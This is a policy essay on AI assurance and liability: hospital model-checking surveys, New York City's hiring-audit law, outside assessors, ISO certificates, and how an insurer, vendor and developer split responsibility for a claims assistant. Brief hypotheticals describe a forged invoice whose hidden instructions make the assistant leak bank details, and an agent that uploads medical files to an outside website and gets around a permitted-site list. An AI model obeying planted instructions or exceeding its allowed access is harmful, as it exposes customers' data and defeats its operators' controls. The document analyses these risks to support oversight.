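Evidence from older risks is mixed on whether insurance reduces harm. Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi estimated in 1989 that American workplace deaths would rise by more than 20% without workers' compensation insurance, which costs many employers more if their staff have more accidents. But Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found in 2004 that compulsory car insurance in American states led to more road deaths, apparently because insured drivers took less care.

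Liability can also lead people to take extra precautions that don't make anyone safer. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber (2019) studied American military hospitals, where serving personnel couldn't sue over their treatment but their families could. Hospitals spent about 5% less on inpatients who couldn't sue, with no measurable harm to their health. An AI vendor that fears lawsuits might likewise add warnings and paperwork that prevent few errors.

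Cyber insurance is the closest comparison for insuring AI. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research centre, concluded in 2021 that cyber insurance had yet to deliver most of the security improvements its supporters expected. Insurers often lacked the data to tell which precautions reduced losses.

The Workday case shows another way liability can undermine safety. After the ruling on Workday's bias tests, Maatman and colleagues advised companies to put lawyers in charge of such tests to keep the results confidential. A vendor that follows this advice has a reason to withhold the results from its customers, who need them to decide whether the product is safe to use.

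There is too little claims data to show whether insurance makes AI safer. Suppose an underwriter covers 200 AI systems for a year, with up to £1 million for each, and receives no claims. The yearly chance of a claim could still be as high as 1.5%, by the shortcut used for the insurer's tests. The fair price for the risk could be anywhere from almost nothing to £15,000 a policy, so the underwriter can't tell how large a discount good testing deserves. If all 200 systems run on the same model, even that range is unreliable, because one fault could cause 200 claims in a week.

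## Do deployers make these checks, and can outside assessors help?

An underwriter who wants to charge careful organisations less has to know which ones are careful. Some of the best figures on how often deployers check their AI systems come from American hospitals, many of which use models to predict, for example, which patients are likely to get worse.

### How often hospitals check

In a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals, about 65% used predictive models. Of these, 61% had checked their models for accuracy and 44% had checked them for bias, such as missing more illness in one ethnic group than in another. The figures come from a study led by Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and published in Health Affairs in 2025, as McDill (2025) reports in *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools*.

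The rates rose the following year. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* gives the share of hospitals that checked all or most of their models:

| Check | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Bias | 45% | 57% |
| Performance after launch | Not asked | 58% |

Richer hospitals, and those that had built their own models, were more likely to check. Nong points out that rural and poorly funded hospitals tend to buy models off the shelf, which developers may have designed for very different patients. These hospitals therefore have more reason to test a model on their own patients, but are less likely to do so.

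The gap between hospitals in multi-hospital groups and independent hospitals grew between 2023 and 2024. The share that checked all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 66% to 76% among hospitals in groups and went from 44% to 41% among independent hospitals.

Many hospitals also adopted generative AI without a record of checking their older predictive models. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, found that 47% of hospitals with predictive models made all three checks on most of them, while 33% made none. Of the hospitals that made none, 28% already used generative AI connected to patient records, and another 19% planned to within a year.

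*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports the newest survey, which covered 2,203 hospitals in 2025. It found that 77% used generative AI, most often to draft notes of consultations. The share using generative AI tools connected to patient records rose from 32% in 2024 to 61% in 2025. Richwine and colleagues expect such fast adoption to make good practice and governance harder to establish. Experience with predictive models helps only partly, because predictions can be checked against later events, which seldom reveal a symptom that an AI scribe invented in a note.

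### What self-reports can show

These surveys are good evidence of trends and of differences between hospitals, because every hospital got the same questions. They are weaker evidence of how well hospitals check their models, because a hospital can answer "yes" whether it compared a model's predictions with 50 patient records or 38,000. In 2024, 21% of hospitals with predictive models didn't know whether anyone had checked the models for bias.

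About half the hospitals responded in 2024. The researchers adjusted for features such as size and location, but they couldn't adjust for how careful a hospital is. If 71% of those that responded check their models and 50% of the others do, the share across all hospitals is about 61%.

Official auditors, who gather evidence themselves, have found less checking. Government Technology, a trade magazine, describes a New York State audit of four agencies up to November 2024. State agencies were using AI to monitor prisoners' phone calls and catch fraudulent driving licence applications, among other things. *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight*, a blog post by BABL AI, which sells AI audits, reports that none of the four regularly audited its systems for accuracy, bias or reliability. Only the motor vehicles department had its own AI policy, and the department had exempted its facial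 recognition system. Four agencies are too few to show how common such checks are across government.

Even a list of the systems in use can be unreliable if it depends on self-reporting. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports that state auditors were concerned that New York City relies on its agencies to report their own AI tools. The city replied that its March report had documented a record number of tools. That increase could reflect better reporting, more AI tools in use, or both.

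### New York City's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor test those tools for bias every year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tools.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and ethnic group by dividing the group's selection rate by the rate of the most successful group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8. American officials often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. But Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so it allows an employer to publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though other discrimination laws still apply.

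The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. For example, an employer that gives the score 40% of the weight, the interview 35% and experience 25% needs an audit. Another employer using the same software wouldn't need one if it gave the interview 40% and the score 35%. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its tool, and job seekers can't see how it decided.

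For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for published audits and notices. They found 18 audits and 13 notices. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the other employers had broken the law. Some may not have used such a tool, or may have decided that the law didn't cover theirs. Others may have hidden a bad result or posted the audit where the students couldn't find it. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider cannot tell these cases apart.

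The published results may also be unusually good, because an employer with a bad result has a financial reason to risk a fine rather than publish evidence that a claimant could use. Wright and colleagues calculated that fines for one continuing violation, at $1,500 a day, would total at most $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues searched for hundreds of hours and had found 116 audits by November 2024 (*Auditing the Audits*, 2025). Just over half contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. But the audits often contained little information about a particular employer, because the law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer could rely on an audit that included none of its own applicants. Some audits used invented test data, and at least one used randomly generated scores.

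Missing information was an even bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the sex or ethnicity of some applicants. Suppose a tool advances 50% of men and 180 of 400 women (45%), so the women's ratio is 0.9. If another 100 applicants didn't state their sex, and all were women whom the tool rejected, the women's selection rate would be 180 / 500 = 36% and their ratio 0.72.

When Gerchick and colleagues made this pessimistic assumption for each group in turn, 70% of the ratios they could test might have been below 0.8. When they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the others, 28% might have been. They accept that the first assumption is unlikely, but either result makes a reported ratio of 0.9 less reassuring.

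In December 2025, New York State's Comptroller published an audit of the department that enforces New York City's AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 possible problems. They also tested the city's helpline, which misdirected 75% of their calls, so those complaints never reached the department.

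The department hadn't used its own checklist or consulted the city's technology office. It agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including demonstrations of the tools where appropriate and better handling of complaints.

Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require employers to send audits to the regulator, which would publish them in one place and keep the old versions. This would make missing updates and unannounced changes easier to spot, but it wouldn't reveal employers that had decided the law didn't apply to them. A regulator could find those employers by requiring larger employers to list their hiring tools and explain why any tool they haven't audited doesn't need an audit.

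### What an outside assessor does

An outside assessor could examine the insurer's claims assistant by reading the safety case, checking logs, interviewing claims handlers and running its own tests. The assessor might submit forged invoices or ask different experts to grade a sample of replies. Evaluators inside AI laboratories can't replace an outside assessor, because they assess the laboratories' models and not how an insurer uses them.

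The organisation being assessed usually pays the assessor, as companies do when their accounts are audited. Accountants distinguish two levels of assurance, and the same distinction would be useful in assessing AI.

| | Reasonable assurance | Limited assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Typical use | A company's annual accounts | A review of its half-year accounts |
| Work | Detailed tests of records and controls | Mainly questions to staff and comparisons of figures |
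| Conclusion | The accounts are right in all important respects | The accountant saw nothing to suggest that they are wrong |
| For the £500 payment cap | The assessor checks every payment record and tries to break the cap | The assessor interviews managers and reads the vendor's test report |

Reasonable assurance is a high level of confidence, not a guarantee. It needs a claim that someone can test, such as one about the payment cap. An assessor would struggle to give it for "the assistant is safe", because the industry has no agreed measure of safety.

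### A prototype from January 2026

Kim and colleagues have designed a process for assessors to follow. It has four parts:

- A chart of responsibilities, from the leaders who choose a system to the people it affects.
- Interview questions for each role.
- A grading table that covers every stage, from the decision to use AI through to monitoring.
- A template for the final report.

The assessor grades how people worked and what they produced separately, from "lagging" to "industry-leading". The overall verdict can be that the assessor had too little access to judge the system. Every assurance scheme should allow this verdict, because an assessor who can't see the evidence might otherwise write a vague report that readers mistake for approval.

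The researchers tried the process on two systems. At a large private company, they interviewed four people who had worked on software that labelled business documents. The company had already abandoned the software. One employee said the business had wanted to show that it was doing something with AI. The team hadn't properly consulted the intended users, and another employee described the work as "building something that no one was asking for".

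The second system helped a public agency allocate housing assistance and was still being tested. The researchers interviewed seven people, including staff who used it. One user wanted to know how the model affected people but had no way to find out. Three successive teams had worked on the system, and the same user found it hard to answer questions about work done long before.

Interviews can therefore find problems that a test of the finished model would miss. The insurer could ask its handlers whether they need an assistant before it pays for one. But the researchers didn't examine the data, the models or the documents in either case, so they tried only half of their method. They also didn't interview anyone in need of housing, and without a comparison group, they couldn't show whether the process led to better systems.

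Six experts gave mostly favourable opinions after a ten-minute presentation, but one could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to an outside assessment. Three wanted changes for companies that use another company's model, as most deployers do. PwC, which sells assurance services, sponsors a centre that helped fund the research.

### Building a market for assessors

In its September 2025 roadmap, the UK government counted 524 companies in the British AI assurance market, which contributed about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. Independent assessors made up a relatively small part of the market, and the government identified four obstacles to their growth.

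| Obstacle | The problem | Planned response |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Customers can't easily tell good services from bad | A voluntary code of ethics, and later a professional certificate |
| Skills | Few people combine knowledge of AI, law and standards | A description of the skills assessors need |
| Access to information | Clients hold back data, or don't know what to share | A list of what each type of assessment requires |
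| Innovation | Assessors and developers have few places to do joint research | An £11 million fund |

The tools that assessors use also have quality problems. The roadmap cites research by the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit group, which found that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm.

The government considered certifying assessors' methods or accrediting their firms, but judged the market too immature for either to work fully. It decided to start with individual professionals. According to techUK, the consortium that will build the profession still had to draft a code of ethics and a skills framework for it in June 2026. Until these lead to a certificate, the insurer has to judge an assessor by its past reports, its staff's experience and its independence from the vendor.

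Singapore is moving faster to accredit companies that test AI applications, and announced a scheme for this in May 2026. Accreditation should make it easier for a small deployer to find a competent tester, but it doesn't show whether a particular chatbot works.

### What an ISO certificate covers

A vendor may offer an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as proof that its product is trustworthy. The standard, published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. The organisation must have a policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct the faults it finds. It chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers.

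The standard doesn't set a maximum error rate for the product. Suppose the vendor's procedure is to test each update on 200 messages and release it if none fails. The vendor could follow this procedure and keep its certificate. But 200 clean results are consistent with a failure rate of up to 1.5%, 15 times the insurer's limit of one misstatement in 1,000 replies.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, applies to the companies that issue these certificates. It covers matters such as what their auditors must know about AI and how much time an audit needs. A national body can use it to decide which certifiers are competent. In Britain that body is UKAS, which was running a pilot for certifiers of AI management when the UK government published its roadmap.

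The certificate is still worth having because a vendor with orderly procedures is more likely to keep records, investigate complaints and warn customers about changes. The insurer should check who issued the certificate and whether it covers the team that makes the claims assistant, then ask separately for the product's test results.

### Conflicts of interest and false comfort

An assessor who depends on a client for future work has a reason to be lenient. An experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, suggests that changing how assessors are chosen and paid can help. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors. For some factories, Esther Duflo and colleagues instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report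 falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much the payment method mattered. Smoke from a chimney is also easier to recheck than a language model's judgement. But insurers could copy the arrangement through a trade association. If 50 insurers use the same claims assistant and split the cost of a £100,000 assessment equally, each would pay £2,000. The association would choose the assessor and could pay another firm to repeat a tenth of the tests.

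Narrow scopes are harder to fix, because no assessor can examine everything. Local Law 144 requires auditors to examine sex and ethnicity but not age or disability. An audit could therefore look good even if the tool rejected most older applicants, as Derek Mobley alleges Workday's tool did. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) adds that the rules leave open whether an audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring decision. If recruiters overrule the tool mainly when it favours women, only an audit of the whole decision would find the bias.

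Thomas, Roberts and colleagues (2024) argue in *The case for a broader approach to AI assurance* that assurance should extend well beyond the deployed system, because it overlooks harm from making AI, such as dangerous mining for computer parts, exploitative data-labelling work and high energy use. They suggest borrowing methods from other industries, including environmental reporting and supply-chain certification. This is a fair criticism of anyone who calls a system "ethical" after testing only its outputs. But an insurer can see little of the mines that supply a chip maker, so it would have to rely on specialists in those industries.

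An assessment can also make people more confident than the evidence justifies. Gerchick and colleagues found that one auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked data on the sex or ethnicity of most applicants, and they found no published audit in which it had failed a tool. A vendor claimed that its audit had ensured its screening features were free of any bias, but the public version of the audit didn't appear to give the number of applicants in each group.

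A useful report would list the version, the number of cases, the evidence the assessor couldn't obtain, and the changes to the system that would make the result out of date. Kim and colleagues suggest studying whether regularly publishing assessment reports would discourage companies from doing assurance only for show. Publication might also discourage companies from requesting an assessment, so a law or a large customer may have to require one.

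A vendor that withholds evidence to protect trade secrets can instead let the assessor run tests inside a secure computer system without taking the data away. The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have tried this for model evaluations.

Shared assessments could help the hospitals that check least. Twenty rural hospitals could pay one firm to examine a model they all use, then test it on each hospital's records. The hospitals' own clinicians would still have to decide which of the model's answers were right.

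## Who should be responsible for which part of assurance?

Twenty hospitals that share an assessor still have to agree on who acts on the report and who compensates a patient if the model is wrong anyway. These are separate jobs, but people who argue about responsibility for AI often treat them as one.

Doing a check means running a test or reading a log. Answerability means explaining a decision to regulators and the people it affects, and correcting any mistake. Liability means paying for the loss. In the insurer's case, the vendor might test whether the assistant resists forged invoices, the insurer might answer to a customer whose bank details leaked, and the two companies might split the compensation. An organisation can delegate a check and remain answerable and liable, as TSB did when its supplier's system failed.

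The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecoms and information policy, made a similar distinction in its *AI Accountability Policy Report* (2024). It described a chain from access to information, through independent evaluation, to consequences such as regulation and liability. The chain is incomplete if nobody has to act on the results of an evaluation.

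### Five principles that can conflict

Suppose hidden instructions in a forged invoice make the claims assistant reveal another customer's bank details. Five common principles point to different companies.

| Principle: responsibility should go to whoever... | Points most clearly to | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| controls the activity | The insurer | It decided to let the assistant read customers' files |
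| knows about the risk | The developer | Its tests show how often planted instructions succeed |
| can prevent the harm most cheaply | The vendor | It can restrict each conversation to one customer's file, for all its clients at once |
| profits from the activity | All three | The insurer saves on staff, and the other two earn fees |
| can afford to pay | The developer | It probably has the most money |

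The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) for placing responsibility on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. If a vendor can build a restriction for £40,000, and each of its 50 clients would have to spend £10,000 to achieve the same thing, leaving the work to the clients costs £460,000 more. The principle is harder to apply when several companies must each act, or when nobody knows in advance which precaution will be cheapest.

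Ability to pay matters because a company can't pay more than it has. If the leak costs customers £2 million and the vendor is worth £500,000, customers who can claim only from the vendor lose at least £1.5 million. The vendor also has little financial reason to guard against losses above £500,000. But a rule based on wealth alone would make a rich developer pay for a mistake in the insurer's settings.

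The principles conflict less once the three jobs are separated. Control, knowledge and cost are good guides to who should do a check. The organisation that made the decision about the customer should answer for it, because it can reverse that decision. Wealth and profit matter mainly for deciding who should pay compensation.

### Developers first

By correcting a fault in its model once, a developer can correct it in every product that uses the model. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the Delphi study described below, uses this argument to suggest that developers and governments should keep primary responsibility. It argues that deployers would act too late or on too small a scale against the most severe harms, such as AI-assisted weapons. One of its experts compared developers to social media platforms, which can do more about false information than the individuals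 who share it.

Ian Brown's warning that some small firms can't deal with every risk they inherit supports part of this view. It comes from a 2023 paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI. But the institute also published *Regulating AI in Europe* (2022), in which Lilian Edwards argued that the law shouldn't place nearly all the duties on whoever first puts an AI system on the market, because AI is a system that passes through many hands rather than a one-off product.

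The developer of the insurer's model can't test whether the assistant understands a policy the developer has never seen. If the developer were responsible for every use, it might forbid using the model for claims work. One expert in the Delphi study made a similar point about discrimination, arguing that if the law blamed manufacturers for knife crime, they would eventually make only blunt knives. The comparison only partly holds, because a developer that runs its model online can change or withdraw it at any time, which a knife maker can't do after selling a knife.

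### Deployers first

Joshua New and Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, an American think tank, argued in *How Policymakers Can Foster Algorithmic Accountability* (2018) that regulators should focus on the operator of an algorithm rather than its developer. The operator decides whether to use the algorithm, on whom and with what safeguards. An insurer that expects to be held responsible for every wrongly refused claim has a reason to demand evidence from vendors and to reject those that won't supply it. Customers and regulators also know whom to approach if the operator is responsible.

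One expert in the Delphi study thought it wrong to make model developers mainly responsible for security, because no system can be expected to secure itself. In that expert's view, the weakness lies in the whole AI system, and the organisation that runs it has to keep looking for weaknesses and fixing them.

New and Castro wrote before companies began to build thousands of products on a few general-purpose models. An operator that commissions an algorithm for one purpose can specify what it needs and inspect the result. But the claims insurer has no contract with the developer, and the vendor may refuse to name the model. Only 24% of British financial firms in the 2026 survey said they had deep knowledge of the AI they had bought. Making firms responsible for everything wouldn't by itself give them that knowledge, particularly if every vendor offers the same terms.

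### Division by control

BSA, a trade association for business software companies, wants the law to divide duties by role. Its paper *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain* separates developers, deployers and "integrators", BSA's word for application builders. In an earlier paper, from 2023, BSA argued that a developer can describe the data it used to train a system, while a deployer knows how its staff use the system and what people complain about.

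The Berkeley risk-management profile by Barrett and colleagues has a more demanding version, which covers tasks an organisation has an opportunity to learn as well as those it can already do. A vendor therefore couldn't avoid testing for forged invoices by not hiring anyone who knows how. *Distributing Risk in the AI Value Chain* (2025), by the app makers' trade group ACT | The App Association, describes a conference panel whose speakers discussed how responsibility should shift with each company's knowledge and its ability to reduce the risks it has identified.

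Dividing responsibility by control is better than either of the first two positions at giving each task to a company that can do it, but it encourages each company to define its own role narrowly. BSA's members sell software, so they save money if the law makes the customer responsible for a problem. Some problems also fall outside every company's role. The vendor can test its filter and the insurer can test its payment cap, but both may fail to check whether a fraudster could get 20 claims of £499 past the filter. Under the Berkeley rule, both companies might be able to run that test, so someone still has to decide which of them will.

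### Shared liability

A fourth approach, used in the EU's product liability rules, lets the injured person claim the full amount from any of the companies. In 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission recommended this for cases where companies together supply parts of one product or service and the victim can't show which part failed. The European Parliament proposed in 2020 that operators who share liability divide the cost according to how much control each had over the risk.

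Suppose the leak costs customers £90,000. A court would put 50% of the fault on the vendor, 30% on the insurer and 20% on the developer, but the vendor is bankrupt. If each company owed only its own share, customers would recover £45,000. With shared liability, they could collect all £90,000 from the insurer. If the insurer and the developer then split the vendor's half in proportion to their own fault, the insurer would pay £54,000 in total and the developer £36,000.

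The arrangement protects customers well, but it may do less to prevent the leak. A developer that expects to bear only 20% of the losses has less reason to pay for precautions, just as a vendor with a liability cap does. The companies' contracts may also divide the bill by bargaining power rather than fault. If the developer has a low liability cap, the insurer could have to pay most of the £90,000.

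NTIA recommended that federal agencies work with outside experts and interested groups on how existing liability rules apply to AI and whether they need additions, rather than choosing a formula itself. This was cautious but reasonable, because courts had hardly begun to consider the question.

### What 272 experts thought

The Delphi method asks experts the same questions several times. After each round they see one another's anonymous ratings and reasons, and can change their minds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports three rounds between September and November 2025, with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three. They considered 24 risks and seven kinds of actor:

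- developers of general-purpose AI
- developers of specialised AI
- deployers
- companies that supply computing power or data
- governments, regulators and standards bodies
- users
- other affected people

For each risk in their own field, the experts rated every actor's responsibility from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("primarily responsible"). According to the project's summary page, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, they had to weigh how far the actor should lead efforts against the risk, whether it has the necessary skills and resources, and how much it contributes to the harm. A single score therefore combines several of the principles that can conflict.

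General-purpose developers had median scores of 4 or 5 on nearly all the risks, and governments, regulators and standards bodies did too on most. Other affected people, who were among the most exposed to harm, generally scored 2 or 3.

The paper describes deployers as bearing "moderate to high responsibility across many risks". This description is loose because it applies equally to users and to suppliers of computing power or data, although elsewhere the paper gives users at most moderate responsibility and calls the suppliers' responsibility comparatively low.

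It is also unclear which score would apply to the insurer. In the study, a "deployer" puts AI into products or services for its own organisation or for customers, which could describe both the vendor and the insurer. A "user" relies on an AI system without changing it much, which also describes an insurer that buys a finished assistant.

The experts gave opinions about who ought to act and didn't test whether harm falls when one kind of organisation takes the lead. The researchers accept that disagreements about responsibility are largely about values, which more data can't settle. Of the 227 experts who gave their type of employer, 156 worked at universities or other research organisations and nine at leading AI companies. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but did not influence the results. A bank that buys AI would benefit if more responsibility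 fell on its suppliers.

The choice of risks matters more for the insurer. The risks include an AI arms race, concentration of power, and weapons that could kill a million people. No claims department can do much about these, so it makes sense to look to developers and governments to address them. But that is weak evidence about who should check the refusal of a storm damage claim.

Privacy is closer to the insurer's work, and one expert gave the deployer the main responsibility for it. The expert reasoned that responsibility should fall on whoever controls people's exposure and deals with them directly. Model and infrastructure companies would still have to provide safe default settings and technical safeguards. This was one person's view, but the reasoning fits a claims assistant better than the overall ranking does.

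The researchers say that when several organisations share responsibility, each can catch what another misses, or each can assume that another is doing the work. They call the second outcome an "accountability sink".

### When an agent chooses the method

Reed and colleagues argue that autonomous AI separates control from responsibility. Regulation usually assumes that the organisation carrying out an activity can foresee the risks, control them and explain what went wrong. When an AI agent chooses the steps, the insurer can face penalties for risks it neither understands nor controls.

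They still want the insurer to be the main party that answers to the regulator, but with regulators also taking account of what each supplier contributed, knew and could have prevented. One modest proposal is for regulators to publish a list of the information that firms should obtain from AI suppliers. The list wouldn't bind suppliers, but they would find it harder to refuse to provide the information.

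The separation is only partial. The insurer may not control which steps the assistant takes, but it controls whether the assistant has a payment tool and how much it can pay. Reed and colleagues implicitly accept this when they argue that policies for reviewing an agent's decisions aren't enough, and that firms must restrict its scope by technical means. Microsoft paid for their research, but they recommend extending regulation to companies like Microsoft, so the funding is not an obvious reason to distrust the argument.

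### Why a firm might prefer not to know

Careful monitoring can also create evidence against the firm that does it. An insurer that reads 200 of its assistant's replies a day may discover that the assistant treats disabled customers worse, and after that it can't claim ignorance. Reed and colleagues add that the evidence can spread between regulators, because bias that a firm finds under financial rules might also reveal a breach of data protection law. They warn that firms will prefer not to know about a harm when the knowledge would come too late to prevent it but could be used to prove they were responsible. This is a legal argument about incentives, and they don't measure how many firms monitor less as a result.

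An invented example shows how strong the incentive could be. A fault makes an insurer's assistant wrongly refuse claims from 100 customers a month, and the insurer owes each of them £500 in compensation on top of the claim. With monitoring, which costs £30,000 a year, the insurer finds the fault after one month and pays £50,000 in compensation. The regulator also has a 50% chance of using the insurer's records to fine it £200,000, which adds an average of £100,000. The expected total is £180,000.

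Without monitoring, the fault continues for a year and affects 1,200 customers. Only 60 complain, so compensation comes to £30,000. A 10% chance of the same fine adds an expected £20,000, bringing the total to £50,000. Monitoring is much better for customers, but it costs the insurer £130,000 more, even before counting the valid claims that an insurer unaware of the fault never pays.

Regulators can reward firms that report their own failures. Reed and colleagues cite the Information Commissioner's enforcement policy, under which organisations that report themselves, cooperate and show good controls can expect the regulator to take this into account. Regulators can also require a minimum amount of monitoring, so that failing to monitor is itself an offence. In the example, suppose self-reporting reduces the fine by 80%, and a firm that doesn't monitor has a 20% chance of a separate £500,000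 fine.

| Rules | Insurer's average cost with monitoring | Without monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Neither measure | £180,000 | £50,000 |
| Credit for reporting | £100,000 | £50,000 |
| Duty to monitor | £180,000 | £150,000 |
| Both | £100,000 | £150,000 |

With these figures, monitoring is the cheaper choice only if both measures are in place. The duty alone would be enough if the regulator caught more than 26% of firms that failed to monitor.

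Research on American pollution rules partly supports combining self-policing with government enforcement. The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that disclose their own violations. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found in 2008 that sites were more likely to disclose violations if the authorities had recently inspected them or taken action against them. In 2011, Toffel and Short found that sites that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later complied better. But firms that volunteer may already be more careful than others, and AI failures may be harder to count than pollution.

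The EU AI Act will require deployers to monitor high-risk systems, but this requirement will not cover a motor claims assistant. A duty to monitor needs some detail, because an insurer could satisfy a vague one by reading one reply a week. However, Reed and colleagues warn that detailed process rules can turn compliance into a tick-box exercise. A useful minimum would set a sample size, include planted failures to test the reviewers, and require a named person to act on the results.

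Credit should also have limits. It should reduce the penalty for an honest mistake that the firm reports promptly, but not the compensation it owes customers. A firm that reports the same fault every year without fixing it shouldn't keep receiving credit. Regulators could also treat a firm without monitoring as if it knew what reasonable monitoring would have shown.

Some lawyers would keep monitoring records out of court altogether, so that firms can look for faults without fear that the records will be used against them. That would encourage monitoring, but it could deprive an injured customer of their only proof. It would be better to protect staff's candid comments about a failure but let the customer's lawyers see the logs and test results.

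### Dividing the work on the claims assistant

A workable division gives every task one lead, which makes sure that the task gets done, and says what the others must contribute.

| Task | Insurer | Vendor | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the model | Reads the results | Checks that the model suits the product | Leads |
| Test the finished product | Supplies examples of difficult claims | Leads | Reports known weaknesses |
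| Test it on the insurer's own claims | Leads | Provides a safe copy for testing | Explains unexpected behaviour |
| Limit payments and access to data | Leads and sets the limits | Builds controls that enforce them | Trains the model to resist planted instructions |
| Manage updates | Reruns its saved cases and can refuse | Leads | Gives notice and keeps the old version running meanwhile |
| Monitor live use | Leads | Supplies logs and looks for patterns across clients | Looks for patterns across products |
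| Respond to an incident | Leads, stops the assistant and tells customers | Repairs the product and warns other clients | Repairs the model and warns other vendors |
| Compensate a customer | Leads and pays first | Repays the share its own fault caused | Repays the share its own fault caused |

The insurer leads five tasks because they depend on its policies, customers and daily records. The vendor leads two, and the developer leads one. The developer's part is still significant because a bad test of the model affects every product built on it. For a risk such as help with building weapons, the developer would lead most of the tasks.

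A lead that can't get what it needs should limit what the AI is used for. If the vendor won't supply logs, the insurer can't monitor payments properly, so it shouldn't let the assistant make any. The responsibilities in the table also need contracts to back them. The insurer can recover the developer's share only if the vendor has secured a right to claim against the developer, and only up to whatever cap they agreed.

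It is fair for the insurer to pay the customer first, even when the insurer did nothing wrong. The customer chose the insurer, may never have heard of the other two companies, and shouldn't have to wait while all three argue over what the log files show.

### A downloadable model

Suppose the vendor builds the assistant on a model that anyone can download. The model's developer can't switch it off, correct the vendor's copy or see how anyone uses it. If 1,000 organisations run the model and 60% install a security fix within a month, 400 remain exposed, whereas the developer of an online model could have protected all 1,000 at once.

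Because the developer can't recall the model after release, it should test more thoroughly beforehand. Barrett and colleagues list staged release as one of the controls a developer can use. This gives a small group time to find serious faults before everyone has a copy. The developer should also publish its test results and known weaknesses.

The vendor takes over most of the developer's later work, including the search for patterns in failures, and has to repeat the model tests if it trains the model further. The insurer should assume that the developer will pay nothing after an accident, and ask the vendor for a higher liability cap or proof of insurance.

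### A small charity

A debt advice charity with six staff has a chatbot that 40 people use each day. The charity can't afford a red team and has no bargaining power, so the vendor should lead almost all the testing and set cautious defaults. If the vendor spreads the cost of a £100,000 test over 500 charities, each pays £200.

The charity still has to decide which questions the chatbot may answer, because it knows how frightened or confused its clients can be. It should run the chatbot only if someone can read ten conversations a day, which takes about half an hour at three minutes each. If the reader finds no failures in 30 days, the charity can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1%.

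Liability is harder to settle. Suppose the charity's chatbot gives a client the wrong court deadline and the client loses £20,000, but the charity has only £5,000 in reserve. The charity should answer for the mistake, but it can't cover the loss. The vendor could accept liability for errors on a short list of topics and include the cost in its price. Otherwise, the chatbot should pass every question about deadlines to a person.

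### An agent that acts outside its instructions

Suppose the insurer tells the assistant to settle claims quickly. A customer sends an invoice in Polish, and the assistant, without being asked, uploads the whole claim file, including medical details, to a free translation website.

Reed and colleagues suggest judging an AI system by whether it does at least as well as a person would in the same situation. Employers already accept the risk that an employee may go rogue, and would have to accept a similar risk with agents. By that standard, the insurer is accountable to the customer, just as it would be if a claims handler had uploaded the file.

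The comparison with an employee is less helpful for deciding who should prevent the next incident, because one handler's bad judgement affects only that handler's cases, while every copy of the assistant may make the same choice. The developer therefore has to investigate whether the model tends to send files to outside services, and the vendor has to find out which other clients are exposed.

To divide the loss, the investigators should establish which limit ought to have stopped the upload. If the product offered a list of permitted websites and the insurer left it switched off, the insurer should bear most of the cost. If the product had no such list, the vendor should bear more. If the list was on and the model got around it through a weakness in the vendor's software, the vendor and the developer should both contribute. The developer's share should be larger if its tests had already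 shown the model doing this and it had told nobody.
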